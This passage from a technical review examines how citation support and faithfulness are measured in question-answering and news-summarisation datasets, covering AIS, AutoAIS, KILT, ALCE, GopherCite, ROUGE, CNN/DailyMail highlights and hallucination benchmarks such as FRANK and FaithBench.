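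The opposite error, a matching answer with a citation that doesn't support it, was common in one of the weaker systems, which read 50 passages found by BM25 but cited only the first. Its exact match was 45.6%, but only 16.1% of its answers passed AutoAIS, so at least 29.5% of its answers matched the key but failed AutoAIS. The true share of matching answers without support may be a little lower, since AutoAIS was stricter than the human raters on other BM25 systems. Exact match does not reveal the problem, because this system scored higher on it than the system with the best AIS among those that did not use AutoAIS to choose passages.

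### How well the automatic scores track human ratings

Across systems, AIS had a correlation of 0.96 with AutoAIS but only 0.45 with exact match. AutoAIS is therefore much more useful than exact match for comparing how well two systems cite. On individual questions, AutoAIS agreed with AIS much less, and the level of agreement varied from system to system, so the paper advises against relying on AutoAIS to judge any one answer.

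AutoAIS scores can also differ from human ratings despite the 0.96 correlation between them. The best retrieve-then-read system led the low-resource one by 24 points on AutoAIS but by only 17 points in human ratings.

AutoAIS is less reliable for evaluating systems that also use it to choose their citations. If the classifier wrongly accepts a few of the 50 candidate passages for a question, a system that picks the highest-scoring passage will sometimes pick one of them, and the same classifier can't detect the mistake. Bohnet and colleagues found that human ratings of these systems were lower than their AutoAIS scores would predict, so they left those AutoAIS scores out of their table. Human ratings for retrieve-then-read still rose from 65.5 to 71.4 with this method, so it helps, but its results need to be measured another way.

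### Why the marked passages could not be the answer key

The marked long answer is an incomplete key for checking citations, though using it would have been cheaper. It misses valid passages on other pages and passages that support a different valid answer. Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2020) tried to add missing passages in *KILT*, a benchmark from Facebook's AI researchers that matches eleven datasets, including Natural Questions, to a single copy of Wikipedia from August 2019. For each development and test question, paid annotators judged the original gold passage and four passages found by existing search systems. Three people judged each passage, and it was added to the key if at least two found enough evidence in it to answer the question.

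This work produced the average of 1.57 sources per question. (Petroni and colleagues count Wikipedia pages, although Bohnet and colleagues describe them as passages.) The extra pages include only those that the four search systems found. The researchers also excluded passages that shared less than 10% of their tokens with the gold answers, so annotators could never see some passages that gave the same answer in other words. Petroni and colleagues acknowledge that other pages may contain the necessary information. Agreement between the annotators was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.3, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

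An incomplete key makes low scores hard to interpret. KILT has a combined measure that credits a matching answer only if the system's top-ranked page is in the key. RAG, a system that retrieves passages and then writes an answer, had an exact match score of 44.4% on Natural Questions but 32.7% on the combined measure, so about a quarter of its matching answers lost credit. Some of those presumably came with a poor page and others with a good page that no annotator had seen, but the score doesn't show how many of each there were. A system can also get credit for a page in the key without having found the right paragraph on it.

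Evidence marked by annotators is a better answer key when the text to search is short. In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could pick out the sentences that support an answer from text supplied with the question. On SQuAD, whose question writers started from a Wikipedia paragraph, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama had an F1 of 95.5 without training for the task. On HotpotQA, where the evidence is spread over several articles, its F1 was 52.5. There, 87.6% of the sentences it chose were marked as evidence, but it found only 37.5% of the marked sentences. When the supplied text is short, a low score is more likely to reflect evidence the model missed than evidence the annotators missed, but either could easily be the cause when the source is all of Wikipedia.

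### GopherCite and the 115 questions

Before attributed QA, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) asked people to rate cited answers to Natural Questions. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, they built GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that reads pages from Google Search and returns an answer with a word-for-word quotation. Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. The best version passed both tests on 80% of questions, with a 90% confidence interval of about 6 points either way.

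GopherCite was asked for a West Yorkshire town on the River Aire with a rugby league team. It answered "Castleford" and quoted a line saying that Castleford is home to the Castleford Tigers. Raters found the answer plausible but unsupported. The quotation confirms the team but doesn't mention West Yorkshire or the river.

Bohnet and colleagues criticised GopherCite's 80% figure because it rests on only 115 of the 307 questions shown to raters. The other 192 were excluded because raters had skipped some items, and Bohnet and colleagues found little explanation for the skipping. If raters tended to skip hard questions, the remaining ones would make GopherCite look better than it was.

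The GopherCite paper explains how skipping removed so many questions. To compare every system on the same questions, Menick and colleagues kept a question only if raters had judged an answer from each system. Their results table has 11 rows of systems and baselines. If raters had independently skipped each row's answer about 9% of the time, only about 37% of questions would have had a full set of ratings, which is roughly the share they kept. The large loss therefore doesn't mean that raters refused to judge most of GopherCite's answers. But the skipped questions may have been harder, so the criticism still applies.

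GopherCite's ratings also differ from AIS because raters had to mark an answer unsupported if they happened to know it was false, even if the quotation backed it up. The score therefore partly reflects whether answers are true, whereas AIS measures only whether they follow from the source. The 80% can't be compared directly with the AIS scores of Bohnet and colleagues, which come from different questions, raters and sources.

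Menick and colleagues also had raters judge the original short answers paired with the original long answers. Only 83.5% of these gold pairs passed, so even a complete list of gold passages would have been an imperfect answer key.

### From Natural Questions to ASQA

Attributed QA pairs each short answer with one citation, but chatbots usually write several sentences. Researchers who study citations in longer answers often use ASQA, a dataset whose questions originally come from Natural Questions.

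For AmbigQA, a 2020 dataset, Min and colleagues looked for ambiguous questions in the open version of Natural Questions and wrote out the different readings with a short answer to each. For example, "Who was the ruler of France in 1830?" has two correct answers because the ruler changed that year. At least one annotator found ambiguity in 7,207 of AmbigQA's 14,042 questions, just over half.

*ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) started from those 7,207 questions. The researchers removed 417 with more than six readings and another 474 whose listed readings annotators doubted, which left 6,316. For each remaining question, annotators wrote a paragraph, averaging about 65 words, that covers all the short answers and explains how they relate, for example by mentioning the revolution that changed France's ruler. They also had to give a Wikipedia passage for any information they added.

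ASQA keeps little of Natural Questions except the wording of the questions. Lee and colleagues dropped the gold passages when they made the open version, Min and colleagues supplied new short answers, and Stelmakh and colleagues collected new long ones. A citation score on ASQA therefore does not measure whether a system agrees with the original annotators.

### Citation recall and citation precision

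Tianyu Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) included ASQA in ALCE, a benchmark introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*. (Luyu Gao led the earlier work on *RARR*.) A system must find passages, write an answer and cite up to three passages after each sentence. For ASQA, it searches the same December 2018 copy of Wikipedia that Lee and colleagues used, split into 21 million passages of 100 words.

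ALCE measures citations with two scores. Let sᵢ be a sentence in the answer and Cᵢ the set of passages it cites. Let φ(p, s) be 1 if an entailment model classifies text p as supporting sentence s, and 0 otherwise.

- **Citation recall** for a sentence is 1 if Cᵢ is not empty and φ(all of Cᵢ joined together, sᵢ) = 1. Otherwise it is 0. The answer's score is the average over its sentences.
- **Citation precision** for one citation c is 1 if the sentence has a recall of 1 and c is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if φ(c, sᵢ) = 0 and the other citations still support the sentence without it. The answer's score is the average over its citations.

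Precision and recall here depend only on whether the cited text supports the sentence. They don't use gold passages, unlike the precision and recall used to score long answers in Natural Questions.

For example, a model might write "Ostrey Bridge opened in 1934 and carried trams until 1952" and cite three passages. Passage A gives the opening date, B gives the year the trams stopped and C describes the paint. Together they support the whole sentence, so citation recall is 1. A and B each support only part of the sentence, but removing either would leave that part unsupported, so both count as relevant. C supports no part of it, so citation precision is 2/3.

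Now suppose the system cites A and a new passage, D, which gives both dates. D supports the whole sentence by itself, so ALCE treats A as irrelevant even though it confirms the opening date. If the system cites A alone, both scores are 0, the same as for a citation to the passage about paint. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ALCE can't detect partial support, but their human raters gave credit for it when scoring precision.

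The ASQA results again show that correct answers and good citations don't always occur together. The short-answer column gives the share of accepted short answers that appear word for word in the reply.

| System (2023) | Short answers found | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with 5 passages | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| ChatGPT with 5 passages, best of 4 replies by citation recall | 40.2 | 84.8 | 81.6 |
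| GPT-4 with 20 passages | 44.4 | 73.0 | 76.5 |
| ChatGPT from memory, citations added afterwards | 38.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

ChatGPT gave almost as many correct short answers from memory as it did with passages, but its citation recall was 47 points lower. Gao and colleagues read the replies and found that the text written from memory was often correct but unlike any retrieved passage, which made it hard to match the text to a passage it could cite.

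Choosing the best of four replies by citation recall had the same drawback as letting AutoAIS choose passages. On the replies that people rated, it raised the automatic recall score by 8.6 points but the human recall score by only 4.6. Elsewhere the automatic and human averages were close. The entailment model agreed with the human raters on 85% of individual judgements for recall and 78% for precision.

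### Later scores and objections

Later work has used ALCE on newer models. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports a citation recall of 61.4 and a precision of 58.1 for Llama-3.1-70B, and 62.2 and 62.5 for Mixtral-8x22B. It also describes a test in which the citations were removed from these models' answers and a much smaller 8-billion-parameter model added new ones. For Llama's answers, the F1 was 59.8 with the small model's citations and 59.7 with Llama's own, so by this measure the small model cited sources just as well as the model that wrote the answers.

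Precision scores depend heavily on how researchers define precision. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same systems with ALCE and with a new measure. In one test, GPT-3.5's precision was 39.5 under ALCE and 72.3 under the new measure, while its recall hardly changed, at 23.7 and 26.1. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) adapts ALCE to sources that include more than text, but omits the benchmark's exact-match part as unsuitable for long-form writing.

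Xu and colleagues make the broadest criticism in *CiteEval*, where they question whether entailment is the right test of a citation. ALCE checks only the passages a system cited, so it can't detect when a better source was available, as with the science-fiction script. It also gives no credit for a partly supportive citation when nothing better exists.

Some sentences don't need a citation, such as those that repeat the question or draw a conclusion from earlier sentences in the reply. ALCE gives such a sentence a recall of 0 if it cites nothing, on the grounds that almost every sentence in its models' replies needed a source. In the replies that Xu and colleagues studied, annotators traced 87% of statements to the retrieved passages. They traced the rest, which had no retrieved passage to cite, to earlier parts of the reply (9.3%), parametric memory (3.1%) and the question (0.6%).

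Xu and colleagues collected human ratings of 1,200 replies from four models and compared automatic measures on 1,000 of them. For single statements, they report these correlations with the human ratings:

| Measure | Judging model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAIS recall | T5, 11 billion parameters | 0.41 |
| LQAC recall, a later entailment-style measure | GPT-4o | 0.61 |
| CiteEval's automatic measure | GPT-4o | 0.73 |

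The middle row suggests that much of the weakness of AutoAIS came from its old classifier. LQAC still checks support but uses a stronger model, and it closes more than half of the gap, though it also changes some of the rules, such as how to treat statements that need no citation. The remaining improvement may partly reflect the test itself, because CiteEval's automatic measure uses the same guidelines as the human raters, so we would expect it to agree with them best.

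Even with one measure, rankings can depend on how it treats missing citations. Xu and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 1, first on all statements that needed a source and then only on those that had a citation. Llama-3-70b led on the first score, with 0.909 against 0.898 for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o led on the second, with 0.949 against 0.926. GPT-4o's citations were slightly better, but it left more statements without any. The first score is more useful for verifying a whole reply, and the second for deciding whether to trust a citation.

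### Answers that have gone out of date

Some accepted answers in Natural Questions, released in 2019, are no longer right. For example, Bohnet and colleagues studied the question "when was the last time clemson won the national championship", about an American college football team. The accepted answer is 2016, but Clemson won again in the 2018 season. One system answered "2018" and cited a passage from the 2021 copy of Wikipedia that lists both wins. Exact match counts this answer as wrong, but an AIS rater can accept it.

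A system can do better on exact match here by repeating what was true when the annotators worked. A model gets a point for repeating "2016" from old text or from the Natural Questions training data, but loses one for answering from a current page, which is the behaviour that citations should encourage. Bohnet and colleagues give the Clemson question as an example but don't estimate how many others are like it, so nobody can correct an exact-match score simply by adding a fixed allowance.

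AIS doesn't use the outdated answer key, but its result still depends on the date of the sources. The final of the 2018 season took place in January 2019, and ALCE's copy of Wikipedia is from December 2018, so no page in it could support "2018" as the answer. A system limited to that copy could answer "2016", cite a suitable page and earn full marks, even though the answer was out of date within weeks. AIS would be working as intended, because the page supports the answer.

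The wording of evidence also changes. When Petroni and colleagues moved their datasets to the August 2019 copy of Wikipedia, they searched it for each original piece of evidence and dropped development and test answers without a close enough match. This removed an average of 18% of the data across all tasks except entity linking (matching names in a text to Wikipedia pages). For Natural Questions, they then removed about another 8% of questions while annotating passages, partly to exclude those that the new copy could not answer. Poor original evidence, rather than later edits, may have caused some of these losses.

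Reported scores on these questions should therefore include the date of the collection the system searched and the age of the accepted answers. For questions with words such as "last", "current" or "now", a fair test needs either an updated answer or a date in the question. For example, the question of when Clemson had last won as of December 2018 has the same answer whenever someone runs the test.

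## How CNN/DailyMail pairs articles with summaries

Unlike Natural Questions, CNN/DailyMail needed no annotators because journalists had already written both the articles and the highlights. That made it cheap to collect about 312,000 pairs, but it also meant nobody checked whether each article supported its highlights.

### From reading test to summarisation dataset

Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues first collected the data as a reading test, described in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015). They gathered CNN articles from April 2007 and Daily Mail articles from June 2010, both through the end of April 2015. They turned the highlights into fill-in-the-blank questions by hiding one name at a time. For example, one highlight became a question about which producer would not press charges against the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson. A program had to find the name, Oisin Tymon,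 in the article.

Hermann and colleagues wanted the answers to come from the article. A program that had read enough of the Daily Mail could complete "Could Saccharin help beat X?" with "cancer" without looking at the story. They therefore replaced every name with a marker such as "ent193" and reshuffled the markers each time a program saw the article, so facts memorized in training were of little use. Guessing the most frequent name in the article still gave the right answer to 30.5% of the CNN questions. A year later, in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) reached 73.6% on the CNN questions and 76.6% on the Daily Mail questions with fairly simple systems, which they believed was close to the highest possible score.

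Nallapati, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Abstractive Text Summarization using Sequence-to-sequence RNNs and Beyond*, converted the data for summarisation by restoring the hidden names and joining each article's highlights, in their original order, into one summary. They released one version with markers in place of names and one with the real names, but used only the first in their own experiments. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, used the real names. In their version, the average article has 781 tokens, and the average summary has 56 tokens in just under four sentences.

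Both changes can affect whether a model's summary is supported by the article. With real names, a model may identify the people in a story and add details from its training data. The conversion also removed a safeguard, because Hermann and colleagues had discarded every question whose answer did not appear in the article, but Nallapati and colleagues restored all the highlights in full, including any names the article never mentions.

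The size of the training set varies slightly between versions. The table includes the copy distributed with TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

| Version | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermann and colleagues (articles) | 287,227 | 13,368 | 11,490 |
| Nallapati and colleagues | 286,817 | 13,368 | 11,487 |
| See and colleagues | 287,226 | 13,368 | 11,490 |
| TensorFlow | 287,113 | 13,368 | 11,490 |

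These differences are too small to affect most results. How the articles are split into training, validation and test sets matters more. All the validation articles date from March 2015 and all the test articles from April 2015. The Daily Mail supplied about 90% of the test articles but only 69% of the training articles. A test score therefore mostly reflects how well a system summarises Daily Mail articles from April 2015.

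### One article and its highlights

One CNN article in the test set covers a day of attacks in Egypt's northern Sinai. It opens with the death toll of at least 12, describes a car bombing and an earlier ambush, and then turns to a third attack, a reshuffle of military commanders and the history of the insurgency. Its three highlights are paraphrased below, each with the sentence that best supports it.

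| Highlight | Support in the article |
|---|---|
| A car bomb near a police station killed six people, including one civilian | Second sentence, which gives the same details |
| Six others died when attackers struck their armoured vehicle on a highway in northern Sinai | Fifth sentence, which lists the dead as a first lieutenant, a sergeant and four conscripts |
| Ansar Beit al-Maqdis, an affiliate of ISIS, claimed responsibility | Fourth sentence, which covers both attacks |

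The article supports all three highlights, although a reader has to add one, one and four to get the "six others". But the dataset does not include the right-hand column, so anyone who wants to use the highlights to test citations has to work out those links first.

### Guessing the links from shared words

The easiest way to find the article sentence that a highlight is based on is to look for shared words. Nallapati and colleagues matched individual names this way to train their model to copy names from the article. Whenever a name in the summary also appeared in the article, they trained the model with its position there, using the first occurrence if there were several.

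That rule is good enough to teach a model to copy, since the name is the same wherever it occurs. It is less reliable for finding the text that supports a highlight. In the second Sinai highlight, the rule would link "northern Sinai" to the article's opening sentence, which mentions a highway attack but not the armoured vehicle or the number of soldiers killed. If the rule covered every word, it would link "six" to the article's first use of the word, which refers to six different victims, those of the car bombing.

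Comparing whole sentences works better here. The fifth sentence of the article contains 12 of the highlight's 16 words, while the opening sentence contains only seven. But this method works only if the journalist reused the article's wording. See and colleagues quote the highlight "more questions than answers emerge in controversial s.c. police shooting", from an article about a video that exposed discrepancies in officers' reports. It shares only "in", "police" and "shooting" with the article's opening sentence, and those words could appear in almost any sentence of that story.

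Word overlap can also match a highlight to text that doesn't fully support it. Another CNN article in the test set describes the actor Michael Keaton hosting the comedy show *Saturday Night Live*. One of its highlights begins "in 2015" and mentions Keaton's brief nods to two old roles. The article's opening covers the nods and shares eight of the highlight's 13 words, so a matching program would probably pair the two. But the article dates the show only as "this weekend" and never gives the year. A reader in April 2015 would have known the year, but a rater following the AIS rules has only the text and would probably reject the highlight.

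Asking people to mark the sentences would avoid these mistakes, though they might not agree on which ones to mark. For *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues asked five people to summarize each of 100 news articles and mark the sentences they had based their summary on. On average, at least three of the five agreed on only 0.6 sentences per article. When the summaries had to answer three set questions, the average rose to 1.4. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what to include, so people might agree more if they were all looking for support for the same highlight.

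### Highlights that are not summaries

In *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*, Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022) point out that highlights have a different purpose from summaries. A highlight can encourage people to read the story, and it may exaggerate or mention something that the article leaves out. One of their examples is an article about a reality-television star's wedding plans, for which the entire reference summary is "Bachelorette spoiler alert". A good summary of the article would get almost no credit when scored against that reference.

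Other reference summaries contain unwanted material from the web page. Kryściński and colleagues found links to other articles, placeholder text, stray HTML code or passages with no information in 0.47% of the training summaries, 5.92% of the validation summaries and 4.19% (about 480) of the test summaries. For example, one set of highlights about the footballer Michael Carrick ends with an invitation to read about a Christmas party.

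The noise is roughly ten times as common in the test set as in the training set. The test set's larger share of Daily Mail articles can't explain this, because even if all the noise came from the Daily Mail at a constant rate, a noise rate of 4.19% in the test set would imply more than 3% in the training set. The sites may have changed their page layout shortly before the test articles appeared, which would affect the last two months far more than the years of training data.

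These percentages are also minimums, because Kryściński and colleagues counted only flaws that simple search patterns could detect. Their search would not have caught the missing year in the Keaton article, because that highlight looks normal.

### AIS ratings of the highlights

Rashkin and colleagues measured how often the articles support their highlights. They took 200 random examples from the test set and asked raters the two AIS questions about the highlights and about summaries from three systems. MatchSum copies whole sentences from the article. The pointer-generator, which See and colleagues built, can copy a word from the article or choose one from its vocabulary. BigBird writes its summaries word by word and has no special mechanism for copying.

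| Summary | Interpretable | Supported, among interpretable summaries | Interpretable and supported, among all summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchSum | 90.0% | 99.4% | 89.5% |
| Pointer-generator | 90.0% | 97.8% | 88.0% |
| BigBird | 90.0% | 87.2% | 78.5% |
| Highlights | 86.0% | 54.1% | 46.5% |

The highlights were supported by their articles far less often than any of the systems' summaries were. Of the roughly 172 interpretable sets of highlights in the sample, 54.1% were supported, so nearly half would be bad examples for a researcher who used them as a model of supported writing. The margin of error is roughly 7 percentage points, much smaller than the gap between the highlights and BigBird.

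Raters judged each set of highlights as a whole, so one unsupported highlight was enough to fail the set. The figure therefore does not mean that almost half of all individual highlights lack support. If each set had 3.75 highlights and they failed independently of one another, about 85% of individual highlights would have support, since 0.85 to the power of 3.75 is about 0.54.

The support ratings are more reliable than the interpretability ratings. Two of the paper's authors rated 50 of the summaries themselves. They agreed with the raters on interpretability no more often than chance. The disagreements often arose because the clipped style of the highlights made it hard to decide whether a summary was clear enough. Agreement on support was much better, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

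Rashkin and colleagues suggest that some highlights aren't supported by their articles because journalists drew on a picture or headline published with the article, or assumed that readers already knew something. For example, one article describes the football club Blackpool's talks with an Austrian defender and mentions that the club expects to play in a lower division next season. A highlight adds that Blackpool are bottom of their current division. That isn't in the article, though it may well be true and sports readers probably knew it.

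### Removing names that the article lacks

Names, dates and numbers are the easiest unsupported details to find automatically, because a program can check whether each one appears in the article. Estimates of how common they are differ. *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization* (2021) reports that around 30% of CNN/DailyMail summaries contain at least one name or other entity missing from the article. Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, flagged 74 of the first 100 test summaries but about 35% of the training summaries.

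The 74% figure probably overestimates the share of unsupported summaries. Raters in the AIS study checked every kind of detail, yet they rejected only 46% of the interpretable highlights. The samples differ, but an automatic check can also raise false alarms, for instance when the article and the highlight write the same number differently.

A model trained on such summaries may learn to add details that aren't in the article. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, observed that leading models trained on existing datasets produced names absent from the source. To test whether cleaner reference summaries would help, Flores and Cohan took BART, a language model already trained to summarise BBC news, and trained it further on CNN/DailyMail in several ways. They then counted how many of its summaries contained a name, date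 or number that their program couldn't find in the article.

| Training method | Training examples | Summaries with an unmatched detail |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 287,113 | 68.1% |
| Loss truncation | 287,113 | 58.8% |
| Remove every example with an unmatched detail | 187,465 | 66.7% |
| Remove only the sentences with an unmatched detail | 285,160 | 32.0% |

Loss truncation ignores the training examples that are hardest for the model to predict, on the assumption that these are the noisy ones. It helped only a little because clean and noisy examples were about equally hard to predict. Removing the sentences that made examples noisy worked much better and kept nearly all the articles.

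The reason removing sentences worked is less clear, because removing whole examples made almost no difference, even though both cleaned datasets should be free of unmatched details. One possible explanation is that removing sentences also shortens the reference summaries, so a model trained on them may write shorter summaries, with fewer details that could fail the check. QuestEval, an automatic measure of faithfulness based on questions about the texts, hardly changed, at 0.592 with ordinary training and 0.591 with the sentences removed. The fall from 68.1% to 32.0% is therefore good evidence that the summaries contain fewer unmatched names, but much weaker evidence that they are better supported overall.

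Guo and colleagues used a broader filter, removing any pair that scored in the lowest quarter on at least one of three automatic measures of factual consistency. This left 53.52% of the training set. The filter removes the lowest quarter on each measure however good the data is, so the 46% it removed were not necessarily faulty. CNN/DailyMail scored well above two datasets of BBC news on all three measures, which Guo and colleagues attribute to how closely its highlights follow the articles' wording. When they trained BART on the filtered data, its results improved slightly on two of the measures and got slightly worse on the third.

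### ROUGE

Researchers usually score a summary by comparing it with the highlights, using a family of measures called ROUGE. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Suppose that the reference has r words or pairs, the system's summary has s, and they share m. Recall is m/r and precision is m/s, which gives

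F1 = 2m / (r + s).

For ROUGE-L, m is the length of the longest shared series, and r and s are word counts. Nallapati and colleagues chose F1 because recall alone favours long summaries, which have more chances to include the right words.

A false summary can score higher than a true one. Suppose a fictional bridge, the Ostrey Bridge, was begun in 1931 and opened in 1934. The reference summary is "Ostrey Bridge opened to traffic in 1934", which has seven words, and two systems each write one sentence.

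| System's sentence | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrey Bridge opened to traffic in 1931 | No | 85.7 | 83.3 | 85.7 |
| Vehicles first crossed the new bridge in 1934 | Yes | 40.0 | 15.4 | 40.0 |

The false sentence changes only the year, so it shares six of its seven words with the reference and its ROUGE-1 is 2 × 6 / (7 + 7), or 85.7%. The true sentence rephrases the reference and shares only three of its eight words, "bridge", "in" and "1934", so its ROUGE-1 is 2 × 3 / (7 + 8), or 40%.

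The same difficulty arises with real summaries. See and colleagues cite an article about people-smuggling whose highlight is "cnn investigation uncovers the business inside a human smuggling ring". They consider "smugglers profit from desperate migrants" an equally valid summary, but its ROUGE score against that highlight is 0.

ROUGE also doesn't use the article, so it can't measure whether the article supports a summary. A system that added Blackpool's league position from memory would gain ROUGE points for matching the highlight, but the same sentence would fail the AIS rating. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) provides some evidence of this trade-off in BBC news. With training sets of the same size, noisier references seemed to give models higher ROUGE scores but fewer factually correct names. Flores and Cohan found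 no such conflict on CNN/DailyMail, where removing the sentences with unmatched details raised ROUGE-L from 29.9 to 34.5. A change in ROUGE is therefore a poor guide to whether support has improved or declined.

### Lead bias and copying

News articles usually put the most important information first. Kryściński and colleagues had people read 100 CNN/DailyMail articles and select the most important sentences. Nearly 60% of the selections came from the first third of the article, about 25% from the middle third and 15% from the last.

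A program can exploit this without understanding the story. The "lead-3" baseline copies the first three sentences of every article. See and colleagues compared it with their best model, a pointer-generator with an extra mechanism to prevent repetition.

| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 40.34 | 17.70 | 36.57 |
| Best pointer-generator | 39.53 | 17.28 | 36.38 |

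The model is from 2017 and far weaker than current ones, but it had trained for days on more than 280,000 examples and still scored lower than a rule that needs no training. It also did better when it was given only the first 400 tokens of each article than when it was given 800. About 35% of the sentences in its summaries were copied whole from the article, compared with 1.3% of the sentences in the highlights.

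Copying explains the high AIS scores of MatchSum and the pointer-generator. If a sentence appears in the article, "according to the article" can almost always go in front of it. The exceptions are sentences that lose their context. In one summary about the football club Porto, the pointer-generator copied "however that does n't appear the case for those devoted to porto" but left out the earlier sentences about angry fans that explain what "that" refers to. Lead-3 should rarely have this problem because it keeps the article's opening intact. Rashkin and colleagues did not rate Lead-3, but it would probably score close to MatchSum's 99.4%.

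Such a score would not measure skill at finding sources. Lead-3 copies the first three sentences of every article and never compares a statement with a passage. Only because of this copying does its output have the right source in both the corroborative sense, since those sentences support it, and the contributive sense, since it depends on them. A harder test would ask the system to find the evidence for a statement that rewords the article or combines several details, such as the "six others" killed in Sinai.

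Lead bias can make even that test too easy. News summaries tend to draw on the opening of the article, so a program that always names the first few sentences as the source will often be right. Experiments that use the articles without their highlights, as ContextCite does, avoid the faulty references but still face this problem, so they need to compare any method for finding sources with a baseline that always picks the opening sentences.

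## Judging whether summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles are faithful

Because so many highlights lack support in their articles, researchers often judge whether a model's summary is faithful without using the highlights. People or an automatic checker compare the summary with the article and mark any unsupported parts, which researchers usually call hallucinations. This method needs only articles, so most collections of such judgements mix CNN/DailyMail with other texts, and it takes some care to tell which results apply to CNN/DailyMail.

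### Contradictions, inventions and true additions

An unfaithful summary may contradict the article. Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, gives an example in its 2023 post *Cut the Bull... Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models*. The article described the actor Mark Wahlberg as a fan of the boxer Manny Pacquiao, but the model's summary described Pacquiao as the fan.

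A summary may instead add something that the article neither states nor implies. In another of Vectara's examples, police found plants in what they called an elaborate grow house. PaLM's summary described the plants as cannabis worth an estimated £100,000. Cannabis is a reasonable guess, but nothing in the passage suggests a price.

A model can also add true information that its source doesn't support. Vectara gave a chat version of PaLM one sentence about Veeru Devgan, an Indian stunt choreographer and film director. The model correctly added that Devgan was the father of the actor Ajay Devgn, but it also said he had directed the film *Zakhm*, which Mahesh Bhatt directed. The sentence supports neither addition, so both would fail an AIS rating, and someone who has only the sentence can't tell which one is true.

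Readers may welcome a true addition, but anyone who follows the citation to check it will find nothing there. Bao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FaithBench*, call such additions "benign" and count them separately. They asked 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, to mark 750 summaries, which ten models had written of the same 75 passages. The choice of what to count changes the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third place on clear, unwanted errors, which appeared in 48% of its summaries. It dropped to seventh when benign additions and disputed cases counted too, which brought the figure to 83%. (All the percentages are high because the researchers picked passages whose summaries had divided the automatic checkers.)

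Benign additions are hard to distinguish from unwanted ones. Bao and colleagues treat "Joe Biden" as benign in a summary of a passage that says only "President Biden", because most readers know the first name. But their annotators marked "the disease" as an unwanted addition in a summary of a passage from February 2020. That passage gave the number of confirmed cases in China and more than two dozen other countries without saying what they were cases of. Both additions are true, and most readers would supply both without noticing. Agreement between annotators was sometimes no better than chance before they discussed their disagreements. Afterwards, they reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.75 when separating faithful summaries from clearly unfaithful ones, and 0.68 when they also had to recognise benign additions.

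### FRANK and the types of error

FRANK, an older collection, sorts errors by what went wrong in the sentence. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) defines seven types. The examples below apply them to the invented page about Ostrey Bridge. According to the page, work began in 1931, the bridge opened to traffic in 1934, and trams crossed it until 1952.

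| Type of error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The action or relation | The bridge closed to traffic in 1934 |
| Entity | Who or what was involved | Ostrey Tunnel opened to traffic in 1934 |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner | The bridge opened to traffic in 1931 |
| Coreference | What a pronoun refers to | Trams crossed the bridge. They opened in 1934 |
| Discourse link | The order of events, or cause and effect | Work began after the bridge had opened |
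| Out of article | The article has no such information | Ada Voss designed the bridge |
| Grammatical | The sentence makes no sense | The bridge traffic have opened trams |

FRANK does not separate true additions from false ones, so the sentence about Ada Voss counts as an error either way.

Pagnoni and colleagues took 250 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 250 from XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. They collected 2,250 summaries, using five systems for CNN/DailyMail and four for XSum. Three crowd workers judged each summary sentence and chose the type of any error they found. On a sample of 201 sentences, the majority's verdict agreed closely with an expert's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86).

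Errors appeared in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of the XSum summaries. The most common errors on CNN/DailyMail were wrong entities and pronouns with a wrong or missing referent, while on XSum they were wrong entities and statements that weren't in the article. A researcher who tests a checker only on CNN/DailyMail will therefore learn less about how well it catches such statements, which are the errors that matter most when a model draws on its parametric memory.

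These rates are out of date because the systems are from 2015 to 2019, and even among them the newer ones did much better. BERTSum and BART, which were trained on large amounts of general text before being trained to summarise, made errors in 23% and 27% of their CNN/DailyMail summaries, compared with 74% for the oldest system.

The counts also depend on the procedure. FRANK's workers found errors in 26% of the pointer-generator's summaries, while the AIS raters rejected only 12% of that system's summaries as unclear or unsupported. The two studies used different articles, but the difference may also arise because FRANK's workers checked one sentence at a time against a list of possible errors, which makes small errors easier to notice.

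### AggreFact and the age of the summariser

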